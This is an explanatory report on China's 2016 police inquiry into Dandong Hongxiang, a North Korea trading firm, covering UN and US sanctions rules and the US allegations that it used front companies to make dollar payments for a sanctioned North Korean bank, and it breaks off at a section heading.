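# China's investigation of Dandong Hongxiang and its selective enforcement against North Korean networks

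## What was Dandong Hongxiang, and which rules did its trade fall under?

Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd. (DHID) was a Chinese trading company that depended on business with North Korea. Its offices were in Dandong, a border city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. In September 2016, Liaoning police announced that they were investigating the company. Later that month, the US Department of Justice announced charges against DHID and four people for conspiring to evade US sanctions (*Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*). The US Treasury put the company and four of its executives on a sanctions list (Toh 2016). The case raised the still unanswered question of when Chinese authorities act against people and firms in China that serve Pyongyang.

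That question now extends to artificial intelligence. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, so theft matters only for the others. If North Korea stole the weights of an advanced model, its agents might work from China or rely on Chinese firms for computers and payments, and only Chinese authorities could search premises or arrest anyone in China.

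### A border trader and her companies

Dandong lies on the Yalu River, opposite the North Korean city of Sinuiju. It has about 2.2 million registered residents, and its foreign trade came to 20.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to *丹東市の概況* (2026), a profile by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency. The historian Adam Cathcart, in The Diplomat's *Unraveling China-North Korea Relations* (2016), called Dandong the world's primary hub for trade with North Korea.

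Ma Xiaohong, DHID's founder, began trading with North Korea in the 1990s, during the country's famine and economic collapse. Like other Chinese traders, she bought scrap metal from North Koreans who were dismantling factories to buy food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the ‘gloves are off’ for U.S*. In the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 indictment, *United States of America v. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd*, prosecutors say she started trading in about 1996 and founded her own company in about 2002. She was a public figure who served in the provincial legislature, was active in the Communist Party and posed for a magazine that she published herself. Her contacts in Pyongyang included Jang Song Taek, the uncle of leader Kim Jong Un, until the regime executed Jang in 2013.

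DHID bought North Korean commodities, especially coal, and used the proceeds to buy whatever the North Koreans wanted. In a slide presentation that prosecutors later quoted, the company said its customers included North Korean state firms buying in bulk, North Korean purchasing agents stationed in China, and small traders without their own licence. It also listed Chinese Commerce Department projects to aid North Korea, so by its own account it did some work for the Chinese state.

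DHID was the largest, by registered capital, of six companies in Ma's Liaoning Hongxiang Group. *In China's Shadow*, a report by the non-profit C4ADS, used company registries, customs data and ship tracking to map the other five. They were a freight forwarder, a travel agency, a border-trade consultancy, and two joint ventures with North Korean partners (a restaurant and the Chilbosan Hotel in the provincial capital, Shenyang). Two of the six companies had offices in the same complex as North Korea's consulate in Dandong. People in the group reportedly owned or ran ten ships, most of which sailed regularly between China and North Korea. In May 2009 DHID also set up a joint venture with the Korea National Insurance Corporation, a North Korean state insurer whose German branch the European Union sanctioned in 2015.

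DHID's closest connection to cyber theft is an allegation about the hotel, in which DHID held 30% and a North Korean organisation held 70%. A defector who had taught computer science in Pyongyang alleged that Bureau 121, a North Korean hacking unit, worked from the building. C4ADS repeated the allegation without confirming it. The defector left North Korea in 2004, and the unit began large-scale operations in China only in 2005, so the account is probably second-hand.

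In its slides, DHID claimed $250 million of trade in 2010, more than 20% of all trade between China and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times could not verify the share, which implies that trade between the two countries totaled less than $1.25 billion that year. Yet North Korea's total trade reached $7.6 billion in 2014, according to South Korean figures that C4ADS cites, and China was its biggest partner. Either trade between the two countries grew sharply within four years or DHID overstated its share.

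Customs records, which are more reliable, show that DHID imported $361 million in goods from North Korea and exported $171 million there between January 2011 and September 2015. The total of $532 million averages about $112 million a year, less than half of what the company claimed for 2010. The company's figure may include deals in which DHID was only an agent and another firm was named on the customs forms. By either figure, DHID was a large trader with North Korea and did little business elsewhere. North Korea supplied 99% of its imports and received 78% of its exports.

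Sanctions specialists would call such a company a facilitator, meaning a person or firm outside North Korea that trades, makes payments, ships goods or hides ownership on the country's behalf. The term describes only a role, and whether DHID broke any law depends on whose law is applied.

### The UN's rules

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, days after a North Korean nuclear test. Its sanctions legally bind member states, including China, because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, according to *North Korea and the UN* (2006), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore. Later resolutions added further sanctions. The most extensive in force during the DHID affair were those in Resolution 2270, which the Council, including China, passed unanimously on 2 March 2016. The text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic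 People’s Republic of Korea* (2016).

None of this made trade with North Korea illegal as such, because the UN prohibitions covered only particular goods and parties. The UN had no ban on North Korean coal until March 2016, and even Resolution 2270 exempted transactions that were exclusively for "livelihood purposes". Once the Council or its sanctions committee designates (lists) a bank or company, states must freeze its assets and stop anyone on their territory from making funds available to it. Resolution 2270 defines the economic resources subject to that freeze as assets of every kind, "tangible or intangible".

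Governments carry this out under their own laws and report to the Council, because the UN has no police or customs officers to do it. A Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions from 2009 until its mandate ended in April 2024. It could investigate and name suspected violators but could not punish them.

Governments also make many of the factual judgements on which the duties depend, including those about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or nuclear uses. DHID advertised several such goods, including tungsten compounds and aluminium oxide, which resists corrosion in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. C4ADS found two shipments of aluminium oxide from DHID to North Korea, worth $253,219, the latest in September 2015, but could not identify who finally used them. Resolution 2270 requires a country to block any item, whether or not it appears on a control list, if "the State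 determines" that it could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes. For goods trucked across the bridge at Dandong, that state is China, so this duty applies only if Chinese officials make the determination. The same wording governs the freezing of North Korean government assets that no list mentions by name.

### America's rules

*North Korea Sanctions*, published by the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), acknowledges that US sanctions are generally broader than the UN's. US sanctions also rest on designation. When the Treasury lists a party, it blocks the party's property within US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it. No American is involved when a Chinese company pays a listed North Korean bank in yuan through Chinese banks.

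Dollar payments can fall under US law even when the buyer and seller are both in Asia. Suppose a company in Dandong owes dollars to a fertiliser seller in Singapore. The company's Chinese bank and the seller's bank each hold a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in the United States. The payment moves between these accounts inside the American banking system. If the money actually comes from a listed North Korean bank, an American bank has served a customer it must refuse. Under Treasury regulations, a foreigner who causes this breaks US law, even from abroad. The charges against DHID rest on this rule. Prosecutors allege that it moved such dollars through front companies whose names and documents hid whom they were acting for.

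Secondary sanctions go further and penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even where no American is involved. A presidential order of September 2017 gave the Treasury this power over foreign banks, according to the Federal Register (2019). A bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction in connection with North Korean trade can lose its US correspondent accounts or be added to the list itself. The order came a year after the DHID case. Beijing objects to foreign states applying their own laws to Chinese persons and firms, which it calls "long-arm jurisdiction".

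Even where American law covers conduct in China, American agents cannot search an office in Dandong. They can ask Chinese authorities for evidence in a criminal case, such as bank records or a witness statement, through a formal request for mutual legal assistance. The two countries have no treaty for extraditing the accused, which is why the Los Angeles Times judged Ma unlikely ever to stand trial.

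### A bank on one list and not the other

Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (KKBC), a North Korean bank with an office in Dandong, was under U.S. sanctions but not UN sanctions for more than six years. DHID worked with it openly before 2009, according to the sanctions-research firm Kharon. The U.S. Department of the Treasury designated KKBC on 11 August 2009. Its announcement, *Treasury Designates Financial Institution Tied to North Korea's WMD Proliferation* (2009), mentioned the Dandong branch and gave the grounds for the designation. Since 2008 KKBC had moved money, probably millions of dollars, for Tanchon Commercial Bank, the financial arm of North Korea's main arms dealer. Another company in the weapons trade had tried to use KKBC to buy dual-use equipment.

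The Security Council did not list KKBC until Resolution 2270, in March 2016.

On 20 August 2009, days after the United States announced sanctions on KKBC, a US diplomat in Seoul urged South Korea to stop transactions with the bank, which the UN had not listed. A foreign ministry official replied that South Korean law required the government to list whomever the UN listed but gave it no authority to act without the UN, according to a leaked cable that the New Zealand news site Scoop published. C4ADS noted that Singapore also refrained from enforcing sanctions that only the United States had imposed. If close US partners would not or could not act on the US list, it is hard to treat China's failure to do so as a breach of its obligations.

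However, Tanchon was already on the UN list, and the Treasury argued that designating KKBC was consistent with the existing UN duty to deny Tanchon financial services. A government that accepted the American evidence therefore had grounds to stop KKBC handling Tanchon's money well before the UN listed KKBC in 2016. I think this argument holds for KKBC's dealings for Tanchon, but it doesn't cover the bank's other business, and the specific contracts that prosecutors describe in the U.S. Department of Justice indictment were for sugar and fertiliser. It was also up to Chinese officials to decide whether they believed the evidence. China also had a say in when the UN listed KKBC. As a permanent member of the Security Council it has a veto, so no resolution could list KKBC in an annex until Beijing agreed.

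The indictment alleges a conspiracy that ran from December 2009 to September 2015, after the United States listed KKBC but before the UN did. From March 2016, China clearly had to freeze KKBC's assets, and it had ninety days, until the end of May, to close any North Korean bank branches on its territory. But Chinese prosecutors who wanted to punish DHID for the conduct alleged in the indictment could not have relied on KKBC's UN listing. They would have needed the Tanchon argument or an offence under Chinese law.

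### Telling selective enforcement from ignorance or weakness

Selective enforcement means acting against some violators of a rule but not others in a similar position, when the enforcer is obliged to apply that rule. If China ignores a firm that has broken only US law, that is a dispute about jurisdiction rather than selective enforcement. The relevant comparisons are therefore between parties that broke UN sanctions or Chinese law.

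Even then, a government may leave a violator alone because it does not know about the violation, or because it lacks the inspectors and accountants to build a case. Ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation once the Panel of Experts has printed a company's name and address, or a foreign embassy has delivered a file. If nothing has happened three years later, officials have some other reason. If the problem is weak capacity, the harder cases should be the ones that fail. A struggling enforcer would probably miss small boats at night and chains of companies in the British Virgin Islands, but still manage to shut an office with a sign on the door. If the office stays open while the same authorities unravel something harder, weak capacity is a poor explanation. A run of closures just after a nuclear test, or just before an American announcement, also suggests that officials already had what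 they needed and were waiting for a reason to use it.

Nobody in Dandong could have been unaware of DHID's trade, which it advertised on its website as a bridge between North Korea and the world. But its payments were designed to look like someone else's business, and Chinese officials may not have known about them until someone with access to bank records told them.

Such comparisons need caution. Police everywhere pursue big cases first, so the prosecution of a large firm but not a small one proves little. China also does not announce everything it does. C4ADS described China's measures up to 2016 as administrative ones, such as cargo inspections, and an official can also close a business with an unpublicized warning. The lack of a prosecution is therefore weak evidence of inaction, much weaker than a violator still trading at the same address years after its name became public.

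## How did the company give North Korea access to dollars and goods?

After the US Treasury designated KKBC in August 2009, American banks could no longer handle its payments, but many foreign firms that sold goods to North Korea still wanted dollars. American prosecutors allege that DHID paid these firms on KKBC's behalf, using front companies to keep the bank's name out of the transfers. The allegations appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), which FBI agent Bryan Greene swore on 3 August 2016, and its *Indictment*, which a New Jersey grand jury returned in 2019. Neither document is a court finding. The evidence includes bank records, emails and North Korean bank statements, some of which agents obtained with search warrants.

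### From an order to a payment

Prosecutors describe a similar process in each deal. A North Korean company ordered goods from abroad and either deposited money with KKBC or got KKBC to guarantee payment. DHID acted as "third-party payer", paying the foreign seller on the North Korean company's behalf. It moved dollars to one of its front companies, which had an account at a Chinese bank, and the front company paid the seller through an American correspondent bank. The American bank could see only, for example, a Hong Kong trading company paying a fertiliser dealer in Singapore. Neither company was under sanctions, so the payment went through.

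According to the U.S. Department of Justice complaint, a commercial counsellor at North Korea's embassy in Beijing emailed the papers for one such deal to Zhou Jianshu, DHID's general manager, on 1 December 2009. The subject line was "Urgent", and the two attachments were for "CEO MA". A North Korean company was buying refined sugar from a Canadian one. KKBC's Dandong office would pay DHID $6.85 million, and DHID, as "the agent of the North Korean party", would pay the Canadian company $5,887,500. The contract provided for a 10% commission, but DHID stood to keep $962,500, about 16% of what it would pay the Canadian company. Greene does not describe any payment or delivery under the contract.

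KKBC also provided credit. In January 2014 DHID offered to sell a North Korean company 10,000 tonnes of fertiliser if the buyer put down 30% and KKBC issued a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for the remaining 70%, due within three months of shipment. DHID was in effect lending to the buyer for those three months and relying on KKBC to make sure it was paid.

KKBC then had to repay DHID without using an ordinary dollar transfer, which an American bank would have had to block. In autumn 2009 its Dandong office paid DHID about $7.17 million, in two parts, for a shipment of fertiliser. By 2015 they were also settling through a dollar account that DHID held at a KKBC branch in Pyongyang. KKBC credited the account when money came in for a particular purchase, and DHID often withdrew the exact amount at about the same time. Greene calculated that DHID withdrew $11.1 million during two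 periods in 2015, about eleven weeks in all. DHID took $8.3 million of that in cash. The statements list the other $2.8 million as wire transfers, but Greene does not explain their route.

The same account recorded trade in coal. DHID imported about $232 million of minerals and other natural resources from North Korea between 2011 and 2013, according to C4ADS. If DHID owed dollars for coal while North Korean importers owed it dollars for fertiliser, KKBC could have cancelled one debt against the other in its books without moving money across the border. Prosecutors do not describe such an offset, but it would help explain how KKBC could keep funding purchases for six years without access to dollar transfers.

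In these deals, North Korea already had some dollars, as banknotes or export earnings, but could not spend them with sellers who wanted a bank transfer. DHID paid the sellers by transfer rather than sending dollars to North Korea, and North Korea got the goods.

DHID also converted Chinese currency into dollars at least once. Around January 2012, Zhou gave a North Korean diplomat in Nakhodka, Russia, the details of Ma Xiaohong's personal bank account. The diplomat was to send Chinese currency worth about $3 million, and DHID would make a dollar payment on the diplomat's behalf.

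### Twenty-two front companies

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2016), a civil suit to seize the money in DHID's accounts, lists 22 front companies. Thirteen were in Hong Kong, four in the British Virgin Islands, two in the Seychelles, and one each in Wales, England and Anguilla. According to the complaint, DHID controlled the Welsh company, Blue Sea, by 13 August 2009, two days after the Treasury designated KKBC, and the English one, Carbuncle, by 19 August. Others followed as the business grew. In January 2011, a Hong Kong broker sent Zhou the names of 26 "shelf companies" (companies registered in advance for sale), and Zhou picked seven.

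Eleven of the thirteen Hong Kong companies had the same registered address, Room 1502 of an office block in Wanchai. Law enforcement officers who went there in June 2016 found an unrelated company's name on the wall. The Welsh company's address was an unmarked walk-up flat in Cardiff.

The Hong Kong companies were easy to link to DHID through the public registry. Their listed directors and shareholders were mostly DHID's own people, including Ma, Zhou, the deputy general manager Hong Jinhua and the financial manager Luo Chuanxu. But a bank that only checked the parties to a payment against the US sanctions list would have found nothing, because the Treasury did not list DHID or its executives until September 2016.

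Breaking US sanctions is a crime only if the violation is wilful, so prosecutors devote much of the case to what the executives knew. In June 2011 a Panamanian law firm that was setting up companies for Zhou warned him that, because of sanctions, banks refused accounts to companies with North Korean shareholders or chief executives. In March 2013 a Swiss company sent him a list of sanctioned North Korean parties and asked him to declare that DHID was not "in any way linked" to any of them. He returned the declaration on 5 March with what appears to be his signature, along with a copy of the US list that included KKBC. Meanwhile, Hong was receiving KKBC's statements as email attachments with names such as "passport details". This behaviour strongly suggests that the executives did not think the bank was an ordinary customer.

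The U.S. Department of Justice indictment says the front companies had accounts at 12 Chinese banks. The forfeiture suit also covers 12 banks, but front companies held only five of the 25 accounts, at two banks. The other 20 were in DHID's own name. The suit covers the accounts of only five front companies, so the others may have banked elsewhere. The 12 banks ranged from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, one of the country's largest, to the Bank of Dandong, in which DHID owned shares, according to C4ADS. The department did not accuse any of the banks of wrongdoing when it announced the charges.

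### One purchase from start to finish

On 6 March 2013, the day after he returned the declaration to the Swiss company, Zhou offered a North Korean company 20,000 tonnes of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, at $480 a tonne. It would ship from a Chinese port in 50-kilogram bags. DHID would not load the cargo until KKBC guaranteed that the buyer's money was on deposit. By 22 March Zhou had sent a final contract, which promised delivery within 30 days of the deposit.

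According to the U.S. Department of Justice complaint, Luo then arranged in about May 2013 to buy 10,000 tonnes from a distributor in Singapore at $389 a tonne. The named buyer was Hongxiang Industrial Development (H.K.), one of the Hong Kong front companies, but another front company, Fully Max Trading of the British Virgin Islands, paid. Greene says that using several shell companies in one deal is another way to hide who is behind it.

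DHID funded Fully Max's payments to the distributor. Between 6 May and 21 June, it paid $4,835,530 into Fully Max's account at China Merchants Bank. The money moved through a correspondent account at Standard Chartered, which processed it in Newark, New Jersey. This is one reason the case is in a New Jersey court. Fully Max paid the distributor in seven instalments between 8 May and 18 June, and those payments also passed through the American banking system.

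The instalments came to $3,889,388, almost exactly the price of 10,000 tonnes at $389. The indictment, however, treats the whole $4,835,530 as the payment to the distributor. The complaint is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and its figures fit the contract. On those figures, $946,142 remained in Fully Max's account. The $4,835,530 is close to the $4.8 million that the North Korean buyer would have owed for 10,000 tonnes at $480, so DHID may have passed on the buyer's full price and kept its profit offshore. Neither document explains the difference.

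KKBC's name appeared nowhere along this route, but DHID funded Fully Max from an account in its own name and advertised its North Korean trade on its website. An American bank that looked into the sender had reason to ask what the payment was for.

### What DHID charged

Prosecutors say DHID charged substantially more when KKBC was involved than when no sanctioned party was. The complaint gives prices for four deals. Greene calculates some of the markups as a share of what DHID paid and others as a share of what it charged, so the table gives them all as a share of what DHID paid.

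| Purchase | DHID's cost | Price to the North Korean side | Markup on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 2009 (contract only) | $5,887,500 | $6,850,000 | 16% |
| Urea, 2009 | $320 a tonne | $405 a tonne | 27% |
| Urea, 2012 | $425 a tonne | $550 a tonne | 29% |
| Urea, 2013 | $389 a tonne | $480 a tonne | 23% |

Greene interprets these margins as a charge for legal risk. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because neither the complaint nor the indictment gives a price from a deal without KKBC for comparison. The margins are also gross, so they don't deduct DHID's cost of financing the purchases while it waited, sometimes for months, to be paid.

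The 2009 fertiliser shipment is particularly hard to reconcile with this reading. DHID shipped the fertiliser in June, nearly two months before the Treasury designated KKBC, so the parties had probably agreed the price, including a 27% markup, before any US sanction on the bank existed. DHID may have been able to charge such prices because North Korean buyers had few other suppliers, with or without sanctions. The law also changed for DHID partway through the deal. Its front companies did not pay the Singapore distributor until December and January, and by then the payments were part of an alleged crime.

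### How much money was involved?

DHID's dollar transactions through American correspondent banks totaled about $1.3 million in the roughly three years before KKBC's designation. From 2011 to 2014 they totaled about $110 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment. If the second period covers four full years, the annual average rose more than sixtyfold, from about $0.4 million to $27.5 million.

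This is strong evidence that DHID's business changed after August 2009, but the $110 million was not all KKBC's. Prosecutors attribute the growth to KKBC "at least in part". DHID also had other uses for dollars. C4ADS found 164 shipments, mostly of glass products, from DHID to customers in the United States. The total may also count some money twice, once when DHID paid a front company and again when the front company paid a seller. The supplier payments that Greene traces in detail, for the urea deals of 2009, 2012 and 2013, total only about $9.9 million.

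According to the U.S. Department of Justice's forfeiture suit, DHID's accounts received $74.4 million that had passed through the United States during the alleged conspiracy. Of that, $15.6 million came from the five front companies that prosecutors tie directly to KKBC. Nearly $8 million more moved through American correspondent accounts in June, July and August 2016, after the UN had listed KKBC. These transfers involved three other front companies, and prosecutors do not link the transfers to a KKBC contract. But they show that DHID's offshore network was still moving dollars until shortly before the police announcement in Liaoning.

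Some American bankers had noticed DHID. In 2020 journalists published findings from more than 2,100 confidential bank reports, which BuzzFeed News had obtained from the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN. Reporters from 108 media organisations had spent 16 months on them, according to *A roundup of FinCEN Files reporting from North America*, a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Banks file such reports when a payment looks suspicious, so a report does not prove a crime.

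NBC News reviewed the North Korean material, including Bank of New York Mellon documents about Ma and DHID, according to Lee's *North Korea Launders Money Through US Banks Despite Sanctions*, a Korean newspaper's account of NBC's findings. Ma and DHID had used a series of shell companies to send tens of millions of dollars through American banks, by way of China, Singapore, Cambodia and the United States. Some of the transfers had no clear commercial reason. NBC pointed out that the bank had let dozens of transfers through even though Ma had spoken openly in interviews about doing business with North Korea.

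These documents support the prosecutors' account from a separate source, at least on the use of shell companies and the rough scale. They do not show that the money was KKBC's. Lee does not date them, so it is unclear whether the bank became suspicious before or after the Americans charged DHID. Lee also describes the money as going to North Korea, whereas the payments that prosecutors trace went to sellers of goods.

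NBC's larger totals cover suspected North Korean laundering in general, not DHID specifically. The leaked reports covered at least $174 million in suspected laundering through several banks, according to The Hill's *North Korea laundering money through US banks*. Nearly $90 million of that passed through JPMorgan between 2011 and 2013 and involved companies with suspected North Korean ties. Of those companies, Lee names a different Dandong trader and a Singapore firm, so DHID was evidently one of several channels.

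### The same network in public records

C4ADS and its partner, the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, found many of the same people without warrants or bank statements. They did it by tracing ownership, and published the results in *In China's Shadow* in September 2016. They began with 39 cargo ships that the UN Panel of Experts or the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. They looked up each ship's owners and managers in a shipping database, then found those firms' directors and shareholders in company registries. They then added every other company that the same directors ran, and those companies' ships. The list grew to 562 entries: 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. They traced one of the original 39 ships, the *Pole Star*, to a Hong Kong shipping company whose only owner was Ma Xiaohong.

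Being on that list means only that a company has a connection, such as a shared director or address. C4ADS cautions that it often had no financial data on individual transactions and that much trade with North Korea was legal. Hong Kong accounts for 160 of the 248 companies largely because its registry is easier to search than others.

The C4ADS study and the criminal case agree where they overlap. C4ADS found in the Hong Kong registry that Zhou was the sole owner of Fanwell and Win Trade Worldwide. Both are on the FBI's list of front companies, and Fanwell was the named buyer in a fertiliser contract of December 2011 that KKBC guaranteed. Public records showed who owned Fanwell, but the FBI needed emails and bank records to establish whose money it was spending.

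In 2014 Forbes reported that five Hong Kong companies, including Fanwell and Win Trade, had received $300 million, allegedly for diesel, from firms belonging to Tay Za, a Burmese tycoon under US sanctions. Another of the five was Fortune Sun, reportedly a front for Tanchon, the arms dealer's bank that KKBC had served. Apart from KKBC, this is the closest link between DHID's companies and weapons finance. But C4ADS does not break down the $300 million by company, and sharing a customer with a Tanchon front is not evidence that Fanwell or Win Trade worked for Tanchon.

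North Korea's surplus from its trade with DHID was only about $190 million, before the costs of mining and shipping the coal. C4ADS notes that, by one estimate, the full $532 million of trade between them would almost have paid for the country's uranium enrichment plants and for designing, making and testing its nuclear weapons, but this comparison is misleading because the total adds North Korea's sales to its purchases.

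DHID's joint ventures provided services as well as goods. The Chilbosan Hotel shared an address with Silibank, an email relay that carried messages between North Korea and the outside world for a fee. A property company that DHID owned jointly with the hotel's North Korean shareholder held Silibank's web domain. C4ADS found that the sanctioned company Korea Ryonha Machinery and the head of Green Pine, a North Korean arms exporter, used Silibank addresses. That connection is better documented than the defector's story of hackers in the hotel, but running an email service does not show that the operator knew what its customers wrote.

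### How close was this to the nuclear programme?

Press coverage firmly tied DHID to nuclear weapons. A typical headline was *The U.S. Sanctions a Chinese Firm Tied to North Korea’s Nuclear Program* (Toh, 2016). In *US hits Chinese firm with sanctions over N. Korea trade* (Beatty and Handley, 2016), Treasury official Adam Szubin called the company and its officials part of a "key illicit network" behind North Korea's weapons proliferation.

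The Treasury listed DHID under rules against the spread of weapons of mass destruction because it had acted for KKBC. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, KKBC's customers included Tanchon and Korea Hyoksin, a trading company that also had ties to the arms dealer KOMID.

DHID's link to weapons is therefore through the bank and its other customers. The charges concern payments, and the contracts that prosecutors cite are for sugar and fertiliser. KKBC's ledger entries for DHID list coal, pesticides, vehicles, chemicals and general supplies. No charge accuses DHID of buying equipment for a nuclear or missile programme, so "nuclear procurement" is a loose description of the case.

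In 2009 Stuart Levey, then the Treasury's head of financial intelligence, said that North Korea's deceptive practices made its legitimate and illegitimate business virtually impossible to tell apart. C4ADS, which quotes him, adds that the state's control of the economy lets it divert the proceeds of lawful trade to weapons. That argument applies well to coal, which earned North Korea money, but less well to fertiliser, which cost it money. A stronger objection to the fertiliser payments is that the same front companies could have paid for machine tools as easily as for urea, without any American bank knowing. Prosecutors had years of DHID's emails but do not describe such a purchase.

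The evidence on dual-use goods comes only from C4ADS, which found online advertisements for four products that could fall under US export controls. The advertisements show that the products were for sale, not that North Korea bought them. Only one of the four, aluminium oxide, also appears in the customs records. The two shipments were worth $253,219, about 0.15% of DHID's exports to North Korea in the period, and aluminium oxide also has ordinary industrial uses in abrasives and ceramics. C4ADS could not identify the buyers. DHID's sales files might name them, but only Chinese investigators could make the company hand the files over.

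## What did China do in 2016, and what came of it?

Chinese investigators had a chance to get those files in September 2016, when police in Liaoning announced a criminal inquiry into DHID. No findings are publicly known. The closest thing to a result is a short statement from the central government, reported in The New York Times (Myers 2018), that left the inquiry open.

### From a sealed complaint to a police notice

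The Chinese government still favoured DHID in June 2016. That month the Ministry of Commerce licensed it to import oil products, which private Chinese companies can do only with special permission, according to *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. KKBC, the bank DHID allegedly worked for, had already been on the UN sanctions list for three months.

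On 3 August a magistrate judge in New Jersey signed the criminal complaint against DHID, Ma and three other executives, and the court kept it sealed. US Justice Department officials then travelled to Beijing twice. An unnamed American law enforcement official told The New York Times that the visiting officials had warned the Chinese about DHID and passed on allegations that it was helping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Those allegations went further than the complaint, which concerns payments for a bank. The Wall Street Journal reported that at least one of the trips took place in August, according to a Daily NK article reproduced by Katzeff Silberstein, an analyst of the North Korean economy. Daily NK is a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous informants in North Korea and China.

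In early September President Obama met Xi Jinping in Hangzhou and urged stricter enforcement of the UN sanctions, according to an AFP report carried by the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani. On 9 September North Korea carried out its fifth nuclear test, its largest up to then. The following week the Liaoning Public Security Department posted its notice about DHID on a government website.

C4ADS and the Asan Institute published their report on 20 September. Obama met China's premier, Li Keqiang, in New York the same week, and the two agreed to step up cooperation in investigating DHID's parent group, according to DW's *China opposes US sanctions against firm tied to North Korea* (2016). AFP's quotation from the meeting is less specific, referring to cooperation in "law enforcement channels on North Korea".

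On 26 September the Justice Department unsealed the charges and sued for the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts, while the Treasury sanctioned DHID and the four executives. China's Foreign Ministry objected the next day.

The Chinese police notice came at least a week before the American sanctions, but after American officials had shown Beijing their evidence. Anthony Ruggiero, a former Treasury official, was therefore wrong when he told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that China acted against the network "only after the United States issued sanctions". The New York Times' *U.S. Says Chinese Executive Helped North Korea Dodge Sanctions* gives the same order of events: sealed charges, a trip to Beijing, then a Chinese inquiry. The notice also came within days of a North Korean nuclear test, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the test or the American evidence prompted it.

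### When did police detain Ma?

Reports disagree on when Chinese authorities detained Ma. *Chinese Company Charged with Facilitating North Korea Money Laundering* (Ching 2016), a Voice of America report of 26 September, says they detained her "last month", meaning August. Daily NK's informant said on 21 September that police from Shenyang had arrested her earlier that month. Hong, the Beijing correspondent of the South Korean outlet AsiaToday, wrote only that Ma was "already arrested".

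The month matters because an August detention would mean that Chinese police acted on the American evidence before the nuclear test, but neither date is well supported. Ching gives no source for the August date and wrongly writes that the Treasury froze the 25 bank accounts, which were the subject of the Justice Department's lawsuit. The September date comes from a single anonymous informant, some of whose other claims are hard to believe.

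There is better evidence that somebody was holding her by the autumn. Liaoning Darong Information Technology, a company whose board she had chaired since 2013, removed her in November 2016, saying it had "not been able to contact Ma Xiaohong" and that her relatives did not know the details of her situation either. More than a year later, a worker at a business Ma's husband was running told Myers, "His wife was arrested, but he is fine." Myers could not establish whether police had formally arrested her, and no Chinese authority is known to have confirmed an arrest.

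### What the police notice alleged

The notice is very short. In the translation that The New York Times printed, the police discovered "during their work" that DHID and "a relevant responsible individual" had long engaged in "suspected grave economic crimes during trading activities". In AFP's version, the police were investigating the company and its "bosses". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the original may not show whether the police meant one person or several.

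The notice does not name Ma or identify any goods, customer or year. It mentions neither North Korea nor nuclear materials. The police present the discovery as their own and do not mention the American visitors.

"Economic crimes" is a broad category in China that includes smuggling, fraud and tax evasion. Prosecutors could have charged Ma with evading duty on coal without contradicting the notice, so the notice alone isn't evidence that China was enforcing sanctions. Ching writes that the Chinese were investigating DHID for its connection with KKBC, but the police had not said so.

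Chinese authorities did have possible offences to investigate under China's own rules. In 2013 the Ministry of Commerce issued a list of items that Chinese firms may not sell to North Korea, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that it includes aluminium oxide. If DHID's two shipments of that material were of a kind the list covers, the company broke a Chinese rule. The newspaper suggested that aluminium products were one target of the inquiry but cited no source.

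Chinese authorities may also have investigated KKBC. Its Dandong office should have closed by the end of May 2016, but the United Nations Panel of Experts, in its 2017 report, found commercial listings that showed it as active until July. According to the South China Morning Post, the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Daily reported on 26 September that the bank had secretly kept operating in Dandong and that Chinese authorities were investigating it. The Panel's evidence gives some support to the claim that the bank stayed open, but only the JoongAng Daily's unidentified sources support the claim of an investigation.

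Chinese officials had little excuse for not knowing that DHID and KKBC had close ties. The government's own company registry, which anyone in Liaoning could have checked, listed the two as co-owners of a warehousing firm, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Logistics, in which KKBC had invested 9.8 million yuan and DHID 10.2 million. The South China Morning Post dates the firm to 2010, after the US had sanctioned the bank, while The New York Times implies 2009. The registry entry did not reveal the dollar payments, and the venture did not violate any UN listing at the time.

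It is also unclear whether the inquiry ended the warehousing firm. The Panel wrote in 2017 that the firm's registration had been "recently revoked", but the South China Morning Post found that it left the register in April 2015, about seventeen months before the police notice.

### The Foreign Ministry's two messages

On 27 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that China would punish any person or company found to have broken the rules and would cooperate with other countries where necessary, on the basis of "mutual respect and equality". He also said that China opposed "so-called long arm jurisdiction" and had already told the Americans so. Toh (2016), in *The U.S. Is Probing More Chinese Firms over North Korea Sanction Breaches*, reported that two days later Geng repeated both points and added that China would punish violators severely "if there is verified evidence".

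The two messages are consistent. A foreign government may bring evidence to Beijing, but Chinese authorities will decide whether it is sufficient and how to respond. The ministry objected to an American court and the US Treasury making those decisions themselves. It did not dispute the American account of what DHID had done, nor did it say that DHID had broken UN sanctions. Geng did not explain who would verify the evidence or by what standard, so the promise to punish committed China to very little in this case.

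American officials, too, said publicly that they preferred Chinese enforcement. Daniel Fried, who coordinated sanctions policy at the State Department, told a Senate hearing on 28 September that "the preferred option is for China to do more". On the day of the charges, another State Department official, Mark Toner, had presented the case as a sign that the two countries could work together. Beijing protested the next day, which makes his view seem optimistic, but the Liaoning inquiry was already under way and Geng did not say it would stop.

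Inside China the government soon limited publicity. State media carried articles about the case at first, but censors later removed them, according to Myers.

### A vote-buying scandal in the same month

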